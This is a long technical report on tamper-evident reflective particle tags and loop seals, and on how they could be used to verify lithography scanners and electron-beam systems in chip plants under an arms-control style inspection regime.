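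A weak mixture can still work, because a tag carries only its own weight and one that crumbles before it comes loose is hard to transfer. Hill and colleagues had reported this behaviour in their own pull tests on an earlier recipe. Detaching a tag took more force than an accident was likely to produce, and the tags tended to break apart well before they separated from the surface.

The epoxy was a hundred to a thousand times stronger, although the two tests were too different for a direct comparison. Samples usually broke inside the epoxy while the bond to the surface held, but on painted steel at −50°C, the paint failed first. No chip plant gets that cold, but a host left alone with the tool for months could chill a panel to make the paint fail, and the tag might then come off intact on a layer of paint. Inspectors could prevent this by removing the paint before applying the tag.

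An attacker might also try heating the tag. The older resin softens at around 50°C, well above the temperature of a clean room but easy to reach with a hot-air gun. In the pull tests, however, it was, if anything, slightly stronger at 71°C than at room temperature. Merkle and colleagues did not report whether a warm tag would peel off in one piece, and an inspectorate would want to know that before relying on these tags.

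A tag can also become harder to match if the metal it is attached to corrodes. In environmental tests in November 1990, salt fog and fungus corroded aluminium and steel around the tags and lowered the tags' match scores by more than 15 points out of 100. Tags on composite materials had no significant problems. A clean room is dry and free of salt, so corrosion is mainly a concern when a machine is in storage or in transit.

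### Why each light gives a different pattern

Each face of a flake works like a tiny mirror, reflecting a lamp's light into the camera only if the line perpendicular to the face points halfway between the lamp and the camera. If the lamp moves 20 degrees around the tag, the faces that shine are tilted 10 degrees from the ones that shone before. Sandia's later contact readers detect only faces within about one degree of the ideal angle, so two well-separated lamps light up almost entirely different faces.

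In *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, Gonzales, Wang and colleagues found that two pictures of the same tag under different lamps shared on average 0.02% of their features, the same as pictures of two different tags. A forger who reproduced the bright spots from one picture would therefore be no closer to matching the tag's pattern under another lamp.

The same sensitivity makes the tag awkward to read. Tolk says the reader must return to within about a millimetre of its original position, because the pattern changes significantly if it is much further off. If a camera ten centimetres from the tag moves one millimetre sideways, the viewing angle changes by more than half a degree. This uses up much of the one-degree allowance, so some spots fade and others appear. A move of several millimetres would produce a largely new pattern and cause a false rejection.

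Sandia has used two ways to get the reader back into place. One is to put alignment marks in the tag, which the operator lines up with crosshairs or lines on a screen. The other is to set the tag in a rigid frame that the reader docks onto. Merkle and colleagues designed a frame with unevenly spaced pin holes and a notch, so the reader fits only one way. They thought a mechanical fit might be better where inspectors need high confidence, since it doesn't depend on the operator aligning the reader by eye.

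### Cameras and the START reader

The first readers used ordinary cameras, which Tolk compares. An instant-print camera was simple. Its prints looked like photographs of a starry sky, and experienced operators could reliably match them by their "constellations", but could not always see that one had moved slightly, as it might in a careful forgery. Film gave much finer detail, but inspectors had to develop it before comparing images, and by then the host could have moved the item. Sandia settled on video cameras connected to a computer.

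The START version had 20 small lamps and took one picture with each. From every picture the computer kept only the brightest 1% of the pixels, which removed the background and left the flakes. It lined up the new picture with the reference image for the same lamp, and calculated a score:

score = 100 × Σ(I₁ × I₂) / √(Σ I₁² × Σ I₂²)

I₁ and I₂ are the brightness of the same point in the two pictures, and the sums run over the area where the pictures overlap. Identical pictures score 100, and pictures with no bright points in common score 0. Brightening one whole picture doesn't affect the score, because the change cancels out. The computer tried small shifts and rotations, kept the best score for each lamp, and compared the median of the 20 scores with a threshold.

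Sandia and BDM tested the system in Albuquerque from 1 to 7 November 1990. Operational staff, rather than scientists, applied and read the tags. After a trial on a workbench, they read tags on mock-ups of weapons in sunlight, under indoor lighting, in darkness and in the cold. They did not need unusual skill or long training. From the results, BDM predicted that the system would accept a wrong tag twice in a hundred million readings.

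False rejections were a bigger problem, especially in extreme cold. At about −29°C, the portable power supply ran down before the reader had warmed up. Direct sunlight spoiled images, and the reader head was sometimes unsteady. Scores were also lower when inspectors read a tag with a different set of equipment from the one used for the reference image, and 20 further controlled readings confirmed this. Changing the operator affected scores much less.

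Tags inside a chip plant would be protected from the cold and sunlight, but differences between readers would remain. An inspectorate would certainly have to replace its equipment during a treaty lasting decades. It could reduce the risk from these differences by photographing each tag with several readers at the baseline inspection, or by taking new reference images with both old and new equipment before retiring the old.

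The Pentagon ordered development to stop in April 1991, three months before the signing of START. Two of the ten prototype readers already had most of the planned improvements, and BDM took more readings that autumn to choose a threshold. With the threshold at a median score of 20.6, a reader would wrongly reject a genuine tag once in a million readings and wrongly accept a different tag about 3 times in 10²². Raising the threshold to 41.2 would increase false rejections to one in a thousand.

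The figure of 3 in 10²² must come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the results, because nobody could run enough trials to observe a rate that low. More importantly, it is the chance that another ordinary tag happens to match, not the chance that a deliberate copy would, which depends on the forger's skill. The calculation does show that accidental matches are no reason to set a high threshold, so an inspectorate could choose a low one to protect honest hosts.

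A separate operational test in April 1992 found the improved resin tag better than the original. Around the same time, BDM developed a reader for several kinds of tag. A 150-foot fibre-optic cable connected its camera to the computer, so only the camera had to go near the item.

### Matching pictures by their features

By 2009 Gonzales and colleagues had replaced the START scoring method with one from computer vision. It looks for individual details that appear in both pictures and checks that they have kept the same arrangement. This allows for slight weathering or accidental damage, but should fail if the tag is a different one. The program compares two pictures as follows:

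1. **Find features.** The program picks out all pixels darker than a cut-off and raises the cut-off one level at a time, from 0 to 255. Neighbouring pixels join into patches that grow as it rises. A patch that stays almost the same size over many levels has a sharp edge, and counts as a feature. The program then works down from 255 to find the bright patches. One tag picture contained 12,215 features.
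2. **Describe them.** It reshapes each feature into a square of 16 by 16 pixels and turns it to a standard direction. It divides the square into 16 blocks and records how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions within every block. This gives 128 numbers, which stay nearly the same if the camera is turned slightly or the lamp is brighter.
3. **Pair them.** For each feature, it looks in the other picture for the one with the most similar 128 numbers. It keeps the pair only if they are close enough, and if the best candidate is at least 20% better than the second best.
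4. **Fit a transformation.** It takes three pairs at random and calculates the shift, rotation and scaling that would move these features from one picture onto the other. Then it counts how many of the remaining pairs land within one pixel of where they should. After many repeats, it keeps the transformation that the most pairs support.
5. **Reject implausible fits.** An inspector who has lined up the reader properly will produce only a small difference in position. The program therefore rejects any fit that needs a shift of 100 pixels, a 2% change in scale or a rotation of 2 degrees.

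The match percentage is the number of pairs that support the best transformation, divided by the number of features in the new picture. Gonzales and colleagues had 4,932 pictures of 244 tags, taken under lamps in four positions. They chose one picture of each tag at random and compared it with every picture in the collection, which made 1,203,408 comparisons. (Their results account for about 10,000 fewer, without an explanation.)

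| | Same tag, same lamp | Different tag or lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons reported | 1,005 | 1,192,297 |
| Mean match | 45.47% | 0.02% |
| Lowest match | 3.28% | 0.01% |
| Highest match | 55.42% | 0.46% |

Any match-percentage threshold between 0.46% and 3.28% would have separated the two groups perfectly. This gap is much narrower than the difference between the two averages because some genuine pictures were out of focus and had few usable features. All 1,005 genuine pairs passed the final check on shift, scale and rotation, and none of the others did, so that check alone would have classified every pair correctly.

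This is strong evidence that random tags don't resemble one another. The evidence on false rejection is weaker because there were so few genuine pairs. Even with no failures in 1,005 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The paper also doesn't report whether any of the tags had aged or become worn between pictures, as a tag on a working scanner would.

A more serious problem was that the method could not detect changes to small areas of a tag, as Gonzales and colleagues acknowledged. If a host cut out a tenth of a tag and filled the hole with new resin and flakes, the rest would still match, and the score might fall from 45% to about 41%, which would pass easily. This matters most when a tag lies across a joint to show whether someone has opened the joint, because a cut along the joint changes only a thin line of the tag.

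As a remedy, they proposed lining up the two pictures, subtracting one from the other and looking for patches of difference too concentrated to be due to chance, but they had not yet built this step. A year later, Merkle and colleagues were still working on how to distinguish an innocent scratch or dent from a cut or a missing piece.

For now, the inspector has to examine the tag as well as photograph it. Tolk recommends a small hand-held microscope. With it, the inspector can check that the flakes have the right size, shape and material, that the bright spots come from them, and that the resin appears undisturbed. The START reader included a video microscope that could save pictures of anything suspicious for later study.

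### The 2010 prototype

Merkle and colleagues then built an almost fully automated system. A laptop controlled the lights and camera, stored the pictures and ran the comparison, and the operator only had to line up the reader and click buttons. Software read a printed label on the tag to find the right reference image. The label had three letters for the facility, area and room, and a four-digit number for the item. The prototype used two lamp positions for simplicity, but the designers intended to use more in the field to make copying harder.

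They ran 1,543 trials, taking the reader off the tag and repositioning it by eye each time. The system completed 86% of the trials and recognised the tag in all of those, so aligning the reader by eye never spoiled a match. Of the failures, 73% (about 160) came from misreading the label, which was in ordinary print, 25% from capturing the image and 2% from handling the data. Merkle and colleagues suggested using a barcode in place of the printed label, and later Sandia tags have a coded strip across the middle.

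All of these trials used the same three tags. The trials show that an operator can repeatedly return a reader to the right position, which was the main practical worry. They add very little to the evidence that tags are distinct, and the reported results don't include any attempt to pass off a false tag.

### Reading a tag without touching it

The docking frame solves the alignment problem, but it needs a flat surface, and the reader has to touch the machine on every visit. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues point out in *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader* that some hosts may forbid such contact, as a chip plant well might. In some arrangements, the host might apply and read the tag while the inspector watches.

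In 2013 Sandia was designing a hand-held reader and a frameless tag that inspectors could apply to a curved surface. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues describe the design in *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*. The reader would photograph the tag at seven depths of focus, 80 micrometres apart, so that every part of it would be sharp in at least one picture. This would allow a tag 1.5 centimetres long to follow a curve with a radius of ten centimetres. Using six groups of red, green and blue lamps, the reader would take 126 pictures in about a second. The team also considered mixing in a few larger particles that glow under blue light, to help with alignment.

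Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014) built a simpler version, which they describe in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*. It is a ring with handles, three lamps and a camera, and the operator holds it about ten centimetres above the tag. A computer compares the live picture with the stored one and shows the operator two sets of crosshairs and a marker like the bubble in a spirit level. When the crosshairs overlap and the bubble is centred, the reader takes about 100 pictures in just over a second, so the operator only needs to hold the right position briefly. The reader keeps the sharpest four pictures for each lamp.

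In a small test, the researchers took reference pictures of two tags, removed the reader, then came back and tried to match new pictures to the originals. They set an arbitrary pass mark of 5%. All 24 genuine comparisons passed, with scores from 7.9% to 35.6%. Pictures of the same tag under different lamps scored below 1%, and pictures of different tags scored practically zero. The lowest genuine scores were not far above the pass mark, so a larger trial might well produce some false rejections.

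The hand-held reader has to allow for an unsteady hand, so it would also accept a less accurate forgery. It measures a flake's tilt only to within 6 degrees, compared with about 1.7 degrees for the contact reader. But it captures about 12 times as many flakes in each picture, and Smartt and colleagues calculated that these two effects cancel out. Because its sharper camera also measures 25 points around the edge of each flake instead of 16, and halves the error in the flake's position, they rated the hand-held reader about three times as secure as the contact reader.

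They call the estimate very rough, and it is probably generous. It measures how much information the pictures contain, not how hard it is for a forger to put flakes in place. Looser angles make every flake easier to place, and having more flakes may not make up for this if a machine places them. For a scanner, the contact reader looks like the safer choice if the host will allow it, and the hand-held reader would be a reasonable fallback.

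### Developments since 2020

Sandia has continued to work on alignment. A patent by Smartt, Sweatt and colleagues (2020), *Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags*, covers the hand-held design and adds details such as a coloured filter that blocks more than 95% of visible light but lets through light from the lamps. A later Sandia National Laboratories patent, *Augmented reality for reflective particle tag alignment* (2024), covers an idea from the 2013 work. The operator looks at the tag through a phone or tablet and sees two virtual crosshairs, one appearing to float above the other. According to Sandia, lining them up fixes the camera's position and angle in all directions without contact.

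These patents make the tag easier to read, but there seem to be no published trials since 2020 with more tags, aged tags or deliberate forgeries. The tag has remained part of arms-control practice. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) mentions reflective particle seals as one of the techniques American and European laboratories tried in exercises on dismantling warheads.

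The 2019 paper also suggests a way to reassure a host about inspection equipment, and the same method could apply to a tag reader. Inspectors would bring several identical copies of the device, and the host could take apart all but two to look for hidden functions. The remaining two would be interchangeable during the inspection. A chip plant would have good reason to ask for this, since a tag reader is a high-resolution camera with a computer attached.

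An inspectorate that chose this tag would still have some development to do. The START readers date from the early 1990s and ran on processors of that time, and the later readers were laboratory prototypes. Replacing the flakes also took effort, as Sandia went back to the same ore deposit and had the mineral ground to match the old batch. Before the baseline inspection, the inspectorate would need to settle on one recipe, pay an independent laboratory to attack it, and make enough readers to last.

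## Adding seals to the tagged machine

A tag identifies only the part it sits on. If an inspector fixes a reflective particle tag to the main frame of an immersion scanner, and the tag matches its reference image on the next visit, then the frame is the one from the baseline inspection. But between visits the host could have moved the projection lens, one of the hardest parts of a scanner to make, to a machine at another site, and the tag on the frame would still match.

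Inspectors could tag the lens too, but they would have to stop production and open the machine to read that tag, and the operator would object to both. Instead, they could seal the joint between lens and frame, or a cover that anyone must remove to reach the joint. An intact seal on the next visit is good evidence that the two parts are still together, and inspectors can check it without stopping production or opening the machine.

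Each seal needs a unique identifier. Otherwise the host could cut it off, tamper with the inside of the machine and attach another seal of the same model. Many companies sell loop seals, but White, Parada and colleagues at Sandia write in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (2024) that none of the commercial ones meets the requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. One of those requirements is an identifier that inspectors can measure but nobody can reproduce. Every seal on a scanner would therefore also be a tag, and the inspectorate would have to guard against counterfeit seals as well as counterfeits of the machine's main tag.

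### How a loop seal works

A loop seal joins the ends of a wire or fibre that passes through the parts to be held together. Inspectors use one as follows:

1. **Thread the wire.** The inspector passes the wire through holes or brackets on both parts, so that nobody can separate them while the loop is closed.
2. **Close the loop.** Both ends of the wire go into the body of the seal, which grips them and closes in a way that nobody should be able to reverse without leaving damage.
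3. **Record it.** The inspector notes the seal's identifier, the machine, the joint and the date, and photographs the seal if its identifier is visible from outside.
4. **Check it.** On the next visit the inspector examines the wire and the surfaces around it as well as the seal body, because an intact seal is no evidence about a panel it does not cover.
5. **Confirm its identity.** The inspector compares the identifier with the record, either on the spot or at headquarters.

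The IAEA has done this with much the same device since the 1960s. Its metal cap seal is a brass and copper button about the size of a coin. The wire passes through the base, and a double copper cap snaps over it. Each seal has a number. Before a seal goes into the field, staff scratch a random pattern by hand into the inside of the cap and base and record it. To check the seal, an inspector cuts the wire, puts a new seal in its place, and takes the old one back to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the scratches with the record.

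This method is cheap and robust, but it takes a lot of staff time and the results arrive late. An inspector could leave a chip plant satisfied and learn weeks later that the seal from bay 12 was counterfeit. By then the host would have had time to put everything back in place. Tolk raised the same objection to photographing tags on film.

### The replacement for the metal seal

In 2020 the IAEA asked companies and inventors for a better loop seal. Its announcement, *Safeguarding the Future*, asked for ways to authenticate a seal in the field without breaking it, and for materials that would make tampering more obvious. The agency's engineers were also working on their own design. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the need to balance cost, security and ease of use, and the difficulty of replacing a device that had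 become part of the culture of the job.

The agency demonstrated the result, the field verifiable passive seal, in 2022. Its body is aluminium and polycarbonate, and it needs no tools to apply, no battery and no maintenance. The makers etch a unique pattern into the surfaces of each seal's components. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect* (2022), an inspector who attaches a seal enters its location into a hand-held reader, takes three reference photographs and sends them to headquarters. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal with the same kind of reader, which has its own lens and light, and compares the new pictures with the old. The reader also logs who attached or checked the seal, where and when. The IAEA says staff used to manage these records by hand.

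The main advantage for a chip plant is that inspectors get the result quickly. If a seal fails the check, they are still next to the machine and can examine it. The etched pattern is more of a concern because it is a designed pattern, the kind Bauder thought easiest to copy, and a country that makes scanners has excellent etching equipment. There seems to be no public account of how the new seal fared when specialists attacked it. That's normal for a seal in service, but it means outsiders have to rely on the agency's word. An inspectorate could add a drop of the particle resin to the seal body as a second, random identifier, although nobody appears to have tried this.

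The IAEA uses far more seals than any register of scanners would need. Wagman reports that it verified more than 17,000 passive seals, which have no electronics, in 2021. The agency's own figure for that year is 27,900, which presumably includes electronic seals. In 2023 it verified 26,000, or about eight for each of its 3,136 field verifications. An inspectorate that put four seals on each of 25 scanners would have 100 to look after, so the IAEA's experience suggests that the workload would be trivial. A small programme would pay more per seal, though, because it would spread the cost of the readers and of testing the design over far fewer seals.

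The changeover has been slow. The agency planned to expand use of the new seal from 2023 and eventually retire the metal one, but IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, still described the new seal as "gradually" replacing the old. There seems to be no public count of how many of each are in the field. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists work for which the agency wants outside help, including more secure and efficient containment technologies and vulnerability evaluations of unattended equipment. Neither is among the agency's 17 highest-ranked needs.

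### Fibre-optic and electronic seals

A fibre-optic seal replaces the wire with a cable that carries light. In the Cobra seal, which the IAEA has used for decades, the cable contains many thin plastic fibres. When the inspector closes the seal body, a blade inside it cuts some of the fibres at random. Light sent into one end of the loop comes out of the other as a pattern of bright and dark dots, which the inspector photographs. The pattern identifies the seal, and light that still gets through shows that the loop is whole. Inspectors can do all this on site. Because the pattern is created only when the seal is closed, no factory could have made a duplicate in advance.

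An electronic seal records when its loop is opened and closed. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System sends pulses of light through a fibre and logs the date and time whenever the light stops or returns. An operator can therefore open and close the loop as often as the work requires, and the inspector later reads out a list of openings with the length of each. The seal encrypts the list and can send it to headquarters, so nobody has to visit to collect it.

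That system is now giving way to the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. "Asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key cryptography, in which a device signs its data with a secret key and anyone can check the signature with a published one. This would suit a treaty, because the host could confirm for itself that the inspectorate had not altered the log. By mid-2025 the IAEA had installed the new seal at eight facilities in four countries, and it had finished designing a wireless version in 2024. In late 2024 it was still inviting bids for assembly and testing, according to its tender notice *Testing and assembly of Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS)* (2024).

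Electronic seals seem to be dependable. The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its electronic seals, cameras and unattended instruments taken together, which means fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses. This figure counts breakdowns and doesn't measure how well the seals resist tampering. The IAEA also credits the equipment with preserving its knowledge of nuclear material in places that inspectors had trouble reaching, particularly in Ukraine.

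### The loop seals developed for START

American work on START produced three loop seals meant to combine strong identification with a check on the loop. Lawrence Livermore's STAR seal had a cable of 18 glass fibres whose ends met in a block. Nine of the fibres served only to detect tampering. The other nine ran through a coupler, where they lay so close together that light leaked from each into the other eight. The amount of light that leaked depended on the fibres' alignment, which nobody could control.

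The reader sent laser light into each of the nine fibres in turn and measured how much came out of the others, at two wavelengths and two polarisations. That gives up to 9 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 288 readings for each seal, although many would be related, since light leaks about as easily from one fibre to its neighbour as back again. In principle, this leakage pattern is a very good identifier, because it comes from a random process inside solid glass and has no surface to copy.

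The connectors and the scanning mechanism caused so many problems that Hill and colleagues could not collect enough readings to establish whether seals differed from one another or whether one seal gave the same result twice. In June 1991 the Department of Energy told the Defense Nuclear Agency that STAR needed further development, and BDM's work on it ended. The reader has to line up a single fibre with nine others, each with a light-carrying core a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, which is difficult for an inspector to do in the field. It might work better today, since technicians now routinely join such fibres with portable equipment, but nobody seems to have tried it again.

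The agency chose two of BDM's own seal designs for full development, along with BDM's multi-tag video reader. The two seals were the Secure Loop Inspectable Tag/Seal (SLITS), which was meant to both identify an item and secure it, and the Passive Tamper Indicating Loop Seal (PTILS). Both went through operational and environmental testing and reached what Hill and colleagues call the industrial prototype stage, meaning they were ready for field use. There is little sign that inspectors under any treaty ever used either seal.

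### Materials that change colour

All the seals described above depend on someone noticing subtle damage or comparing patterns. Sandia has tried to make tampering obvious at a glance. In an earlier project on enclosures, which protect every side of a box rather than one joint, it developed a material that permanently changes colour when exposed to air. It then built the material into a loop seal called Puck, a clear disc 30 millimetres across and 15 millimetres high.

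The active ingredient is L-DOPA, a colourless chemical. In an alkaline solution it reacts with oxygen to form a dark pigment similar to the melanin in skin. White and colleagues soaked coloured water-absorbing beads in the solution, chopped them up, mixed them with silicone and sealed the mixture inside an airtight shell. The scattered pieces of bead give each Puck a unique pattern that identifies it. If someone pierces the shell, air gets in and the contents turn black.

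The wire was the difficult part because it has to pass through the shell without letting in air. It enters and leaves through rubbery plugs. *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, slides from an earlier talk by Smartt, Corbin and colleagues (2023), describes a plan to hold the wire in place with adhesive. The team decided that glue would not bear the constant 30-kilogram load the IAEA asks for, and switched to a mechanical grip. The finished prototype holds the wire with teeth that work like those of a cable tie. Pulling hard on the wire collapses a small cone inside the seal, which lets in air.

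White and colleagues made 83 Pucks for testing. One darkened accidentally soon after leaving the oxygen-free box where the team assembled it, and four more darkened when someone inserted the wire. The Pucks survived drops from three metres and a crushing force of 350 pounds. When the team drilled a hole a sixteenth of an inch wide in a Puck, it turned black within an hour or two, even if it had previously spent several days at 70°C.

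The Pucks also darken without tampering. Seals kept at 55°C or above were visibly darker within four days, and some kept at room temperature were dark enough after three or four months to look tampered with. The team built 85 more in 17 variations to find the cause, and every design with plugs aged significantly. In slides for the same conference, also titled *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, White (2024) counts about 20 false alarms after 128 days in a batch she puts at 70 seals. The team suspects that the plugs dry out and become porous, and was looking for a better rubber.

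An inspectorate that visited every six months would find many of its Pucks too dark to interpret, so the present version is unsuitable for a scanner. In a chip plant, the operator would also not want a Puck to leak, because the beads are made of sodium polyacrylate and stray sodium can ruin transistors. Plants light their lithography areas in yellow to protect the light-sensitive film, which makes colours hard to judge, though an inspector could probably still tell black from a mixture.

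The underlying material looks more promising than the seal. Pucks without plugs still looked fresh after more than four months. They cannot hold a wire, but a box or panel doesn't need one. A cover with a layer of this material inside its wall would reveal a hole anywhere on its surface. Sandia is also working with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a larger Puck with an embedded chip. A reader could identify the chip from a short distance and check that the wire is unbroken.

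### Which seal for which part of the machine

Anyone with enough time and skill can defeat a seal, so inspectorates have specialists attack their designs, vary the identifiers, and periodically replace both individual seals and designs. White and colleagues note that the longer a seal stays in place, the more time an adversary has to prepare. The choice of seal for a chipmaking tool therefore depends on how often the host has a good reason to open the sealed part and how often inspectors can visit to replace the seal.

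A cover that engineers open every week should have either an electronic seal or no seal. With single-use seals, the plant would need about 26 between half-yearly visits, and someone would have to fit each one. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) studies seals that operators apply and remove themselves, but letting operators do this raises other questions. An electronic seal would record all 26 openings. Inspectors could compare these with the plant's maintenance records and ask about any that were missing or unusually long. If most openings lasted 40 minutes and one lasted three days, they could ask about that one first.

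Even so, an electronic seal's log records when a cover was off and for how long, but not what was put in or taken out. The plant could also easily explain away one illicit opening among dozens of innocent ones. If the machine has a second joint further in that engineers rarely disturb, inspectors would do better to seal that joint and leave the outer cover unsealed. Where the only barrier is a cover that engineers open every week, the electronic seal is worth having. The plant will probably prefer a seal that inspectors read through a cable rather than by radio.

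The field verifiable passive seal looks like the best choice for a joint that engineers open once in several years, such as the mounting of a lens or an electron column. It has no battery to fail, and inspectors can check it without removing it. Its materials should be acceptable in a clean room. White and colleagues used stainless steel wire in a fluoropolymer sheath to match the IAEA's metal seals, and chip plants already use fluoropolymers in their pipework. Inspectors should replace the seal every year or two, even if it looks perfect. A Cobra-type seal beside it would add a different kind of random identifier, so a forger would have to solve two unrelated problems. An inspectorate that could not get the field verifiable passive seal could use the metal cap seal as a stopgap.

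A crated machine in storage is easier in one respect, because nobody has a reason to touch it. But a crate can be unscrewed on any of its six sides, and a loop through the lid protects only the lid. It would be better to run passive loops through the machine itself before the crate is closed, and to put an electronic seal on the storeroom door. The loops would show whether anyone had taken the machine apart, and the electronic seal could report an opening the same day. The nuclear equivalent is dual containment and surveillance, in which two independent systems cover the same material so that it is still tracked if one fails. The IAEA recently approved such an arrangement for a dry storage site in Brazil.

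If a host stored many crates together, inspectors could consider the IAEA's laser curtain, which detects anything that enters a defined area, so they wouldn't have to seal each container separately. By the end of 2024, the agency had installed it at five facilities in four countries. It needs power and a room that people seldom enter, and it makes little sense for one or two scanners. Storage is also harder on a seal than a clean room is, since a warehouse may freeze in winter. The IAEA asked the designers of its new loop seal to make it able to survive three years at any temperature from −50 to 150°C, which is far more than warehouse storage would require.

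### What a broken seal proves

A broken seal proves that the loop has opened, or that something has damaged the seal, since the last inspection. It does not prove that anyone removed a part, or show who was responsible or why. A technician might have caught the wire with a toolbox, or cut it to deal with a coolant leak. An electronic seal records when the event happened, so inspectors can check the time against shift records and alarms, whereas a passive seal shows only that it happened sometime since their previous visit.

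Accidental breakages would be common enough to plan for. Suppose an inspectorate has 100 seals on 25 scanners, and each seal has a 1% chance of accidental damage between visits. The chance that at least one is broken when inspectors return is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the parties treated every broken seal as a violation, they would have a dispute after most inspection rounds, and an honest host would soon regret agreeing to seals.

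A broken seal is a loss to the inspectorate even when the cause is innocent. Anna Erickson, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes seals and cameras as part of a chain of verification over time, which is lost once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras. On a scanner, inspectors could no longer assume that the lens behind the broken seal was the one they had seen before. They would have to open the machine and identify the lens again, which the seal was meant to make unnecessary. If the lens had its own tag, or a surface fingerprint from the baseline inspection, this might stop production for a day. Without either, the inspectors would have to rely mostly on the host's explanation.

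## Where to fix tags on a scanner or electron-beam system

A scanner is a set of modules bolted together, and a tag identifies only the module it sits on. VerWey reports in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024) that an EUV machine travels in 40 containers and that ASML makes only about 15% of it in-house. The inspectorate therefore has to pick a *registered part*, whose presence it counts as the presence of the whole machine. If it picks badly, the host can leave that part where inspectors expect to find it and run the rest of the machine elsewhere.

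The machines also limit where a tag can go. Tagging involves sanding, glue, ultraviolet light and a camera, and much of a scanner or electron-beam system is too sensitive for at least one of these. No manufacturer appears to have published rules for attaching tags, so an inspectorate would have to work out its own from published limits on contamination and interference.

### Inside the two kinds of machine

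A scanner has two main frames. The base frame stands on the floor and absorbs the forces of the moving parts. In a design from a patent on USPTO.report, it can carry the wafer stage, the mask stage, and the optics that prepare the light. The metrology frame carries the projection optics and the instruments that measure position. *Inertial feedback control of a metrology frame* (2014), from Eindhoven University of Technology, explains that this frame rests on pneumatic supports because it must stay free of vibration. *Active damping using Smart Discs* (2008), from the Dutch Society for Precision Engineering (DSPE), describes a lens that hangs in a plate on three such supports.

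In an immersion scanner, the projection optics are a heavy stack of glass lenses in a metal housing, and the laser is in its own cabinet. EUV light cannot pass through air or glass, so an EUV scanner uses mirrors inside a vacuum vessel. Its light comes from a separate vessel, where a laser hits about 50,000 drops of tin a second. ASML's newest EUV model has four main modules, for the mask, the optics, the wafer and the light source. Factories in Connecticut, Germany, the Netherlands and California build and test them separately, according to *The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, 2023). Every scanner also has electronics cabinets and thin outer panels.

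An electron-beam system is simpler. An electron source sits at the top of a vertical column, and lenses below it focus the beam. A deflector steers the beam across the wafer or mask (University of Houston, *Beam positioning*). The column stands on a vacuum chamber that contains a moving stage. On one machine listed in University of Exeter's *Nanofabrication*, a laser measures the stage's position in steps of 0.31 nanometres. The column and chamber rest on a vibration-isolation base, with racks of electronics beside them.

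Some electron-beam systems can fit into a production line. JEOL's *JBX-A9 Series Electron Beam Lithography System*, for example, accepts wafers up to 300 millimetres across, the size advanced plants use, and can connect to the machines that coat and develop the light-sensitive film.

### Particles

The worst place for a particle in a scanner is the front of the mask, because the scanner prints the resulting defect in every field it exposes. *Defectivity Improvements Enabling HVM for EUV Scanners* (van de Kerkhof, Cloin and colleagues, 2019) describes how ASML measures the particles that land there. Engineers count the particles on a mask, expose some wafers and count again. In one example the mask gained three particles over 750 wafers, equivalent to 40 per 10,000. ASML's target for volume production was fewer than one per 10,000 wafers, and its ultimate goal was about one particle larger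 than 32 nanometres a month. A current EUV scanner exposes 220 wafers an hour, or 10,000 in less than two days.

Sanding a metal surface releases many particles, and a chipped tag could also shed them. An average 177-micrometre flake contains enough material for nearly 40 billion particles of 52 nanometres, the size at which a particle on the mask could damage chips of the 7-nanometre generation. No flake would shatter that finely, but a tiny fraction of one would be enough to ruin a mask.

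Plasma is an additional problem in EUV scanners because it charges particles and lifts them off surfaces. It forms when the light hits the hydrogen inside the scanner, which is at a pressure of about 5 pascals. When ASML began testing with the EUV light switched on in 2016, it counted more than 100 times as many particles. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues found that particles come loose most easily when both the particle and the surface beneath it are electrical insulators, as is the case with a crumb of resin on a resin tag.

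Immersion scanners have no such plasma, but their wafers are also vulnerable. The industry's technology roadmap, IRDS (2023), says that particles as small as about 3 nanometres across can ruin an advanced chip and that the best instruments cannot detect particles that small. If the inspectorate sanded near the wafers, it could not prove that it had done no harm. It should therefore sand only where air from the work cannot reach wafers, masks or optics.

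### Vapour

Five atomic layers of carbon on an EUV mirror reduce its reflected light by about 1%, according to van Kampen's *EUV optics lifetime* (2016). Carbon builds up by about 0.01 nanometres a day even if hydrocarbon vapour in the scanner is at only 10⁻¹² millibars. Projection optics should last up to about 30,000 hours, according to *Dynamics of H atoms surface recombination in low-temperature plasma* (2022), and at that rate each mirror would gain about 12 nanometres of carbon over that time.

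Van Kampen reports that carbon absorbs 5% of the light for every 10 nanometres of thickness, and the light crosses the layer on its way in and again on its way out. Each mirror would therefore lose about 12% of its light, and ten mirrors in a row would lose about 70%.

In practice, the hydrogen plasma cleans the carbon off. Engineers in other fields would also bake a vacuum chamber to drive vapours out of its walls, but an EUV scanner cannot be baked after installation (Huijser, van Putten and van der Lans, 2019, *Creating a Controlled Gas Environment for Lifetime Testing of EUV Optics*).

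*EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) describes hydrogen plasma as highly aggressive towards the materials around the mirrors. It can react with certain elements and carry them onto the optics, where the damage may be permanent. Blaser, which sells metalworking fluids, lists 14 such elements, including silicon, sodium, magnesium and manganese. The hematite powder that Merkle and colleagues analysed contained all four, mostly in traces, although silica made up 4.3% of the weight.

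The resin would also give off vapour. Merkle and colleagues found that it lost 0.6% of its weight when heated to 325°C, so a tag with one gram of resin could lose up to 6 milligrams. A layer of carbon one nanometre thick over a tenth of a square metre of mirror weighs only about 0.2 milligrams. The tag would release far less at room temperature, and much of the vapour would miss the mirrors, but the margin is uncomfortably small.

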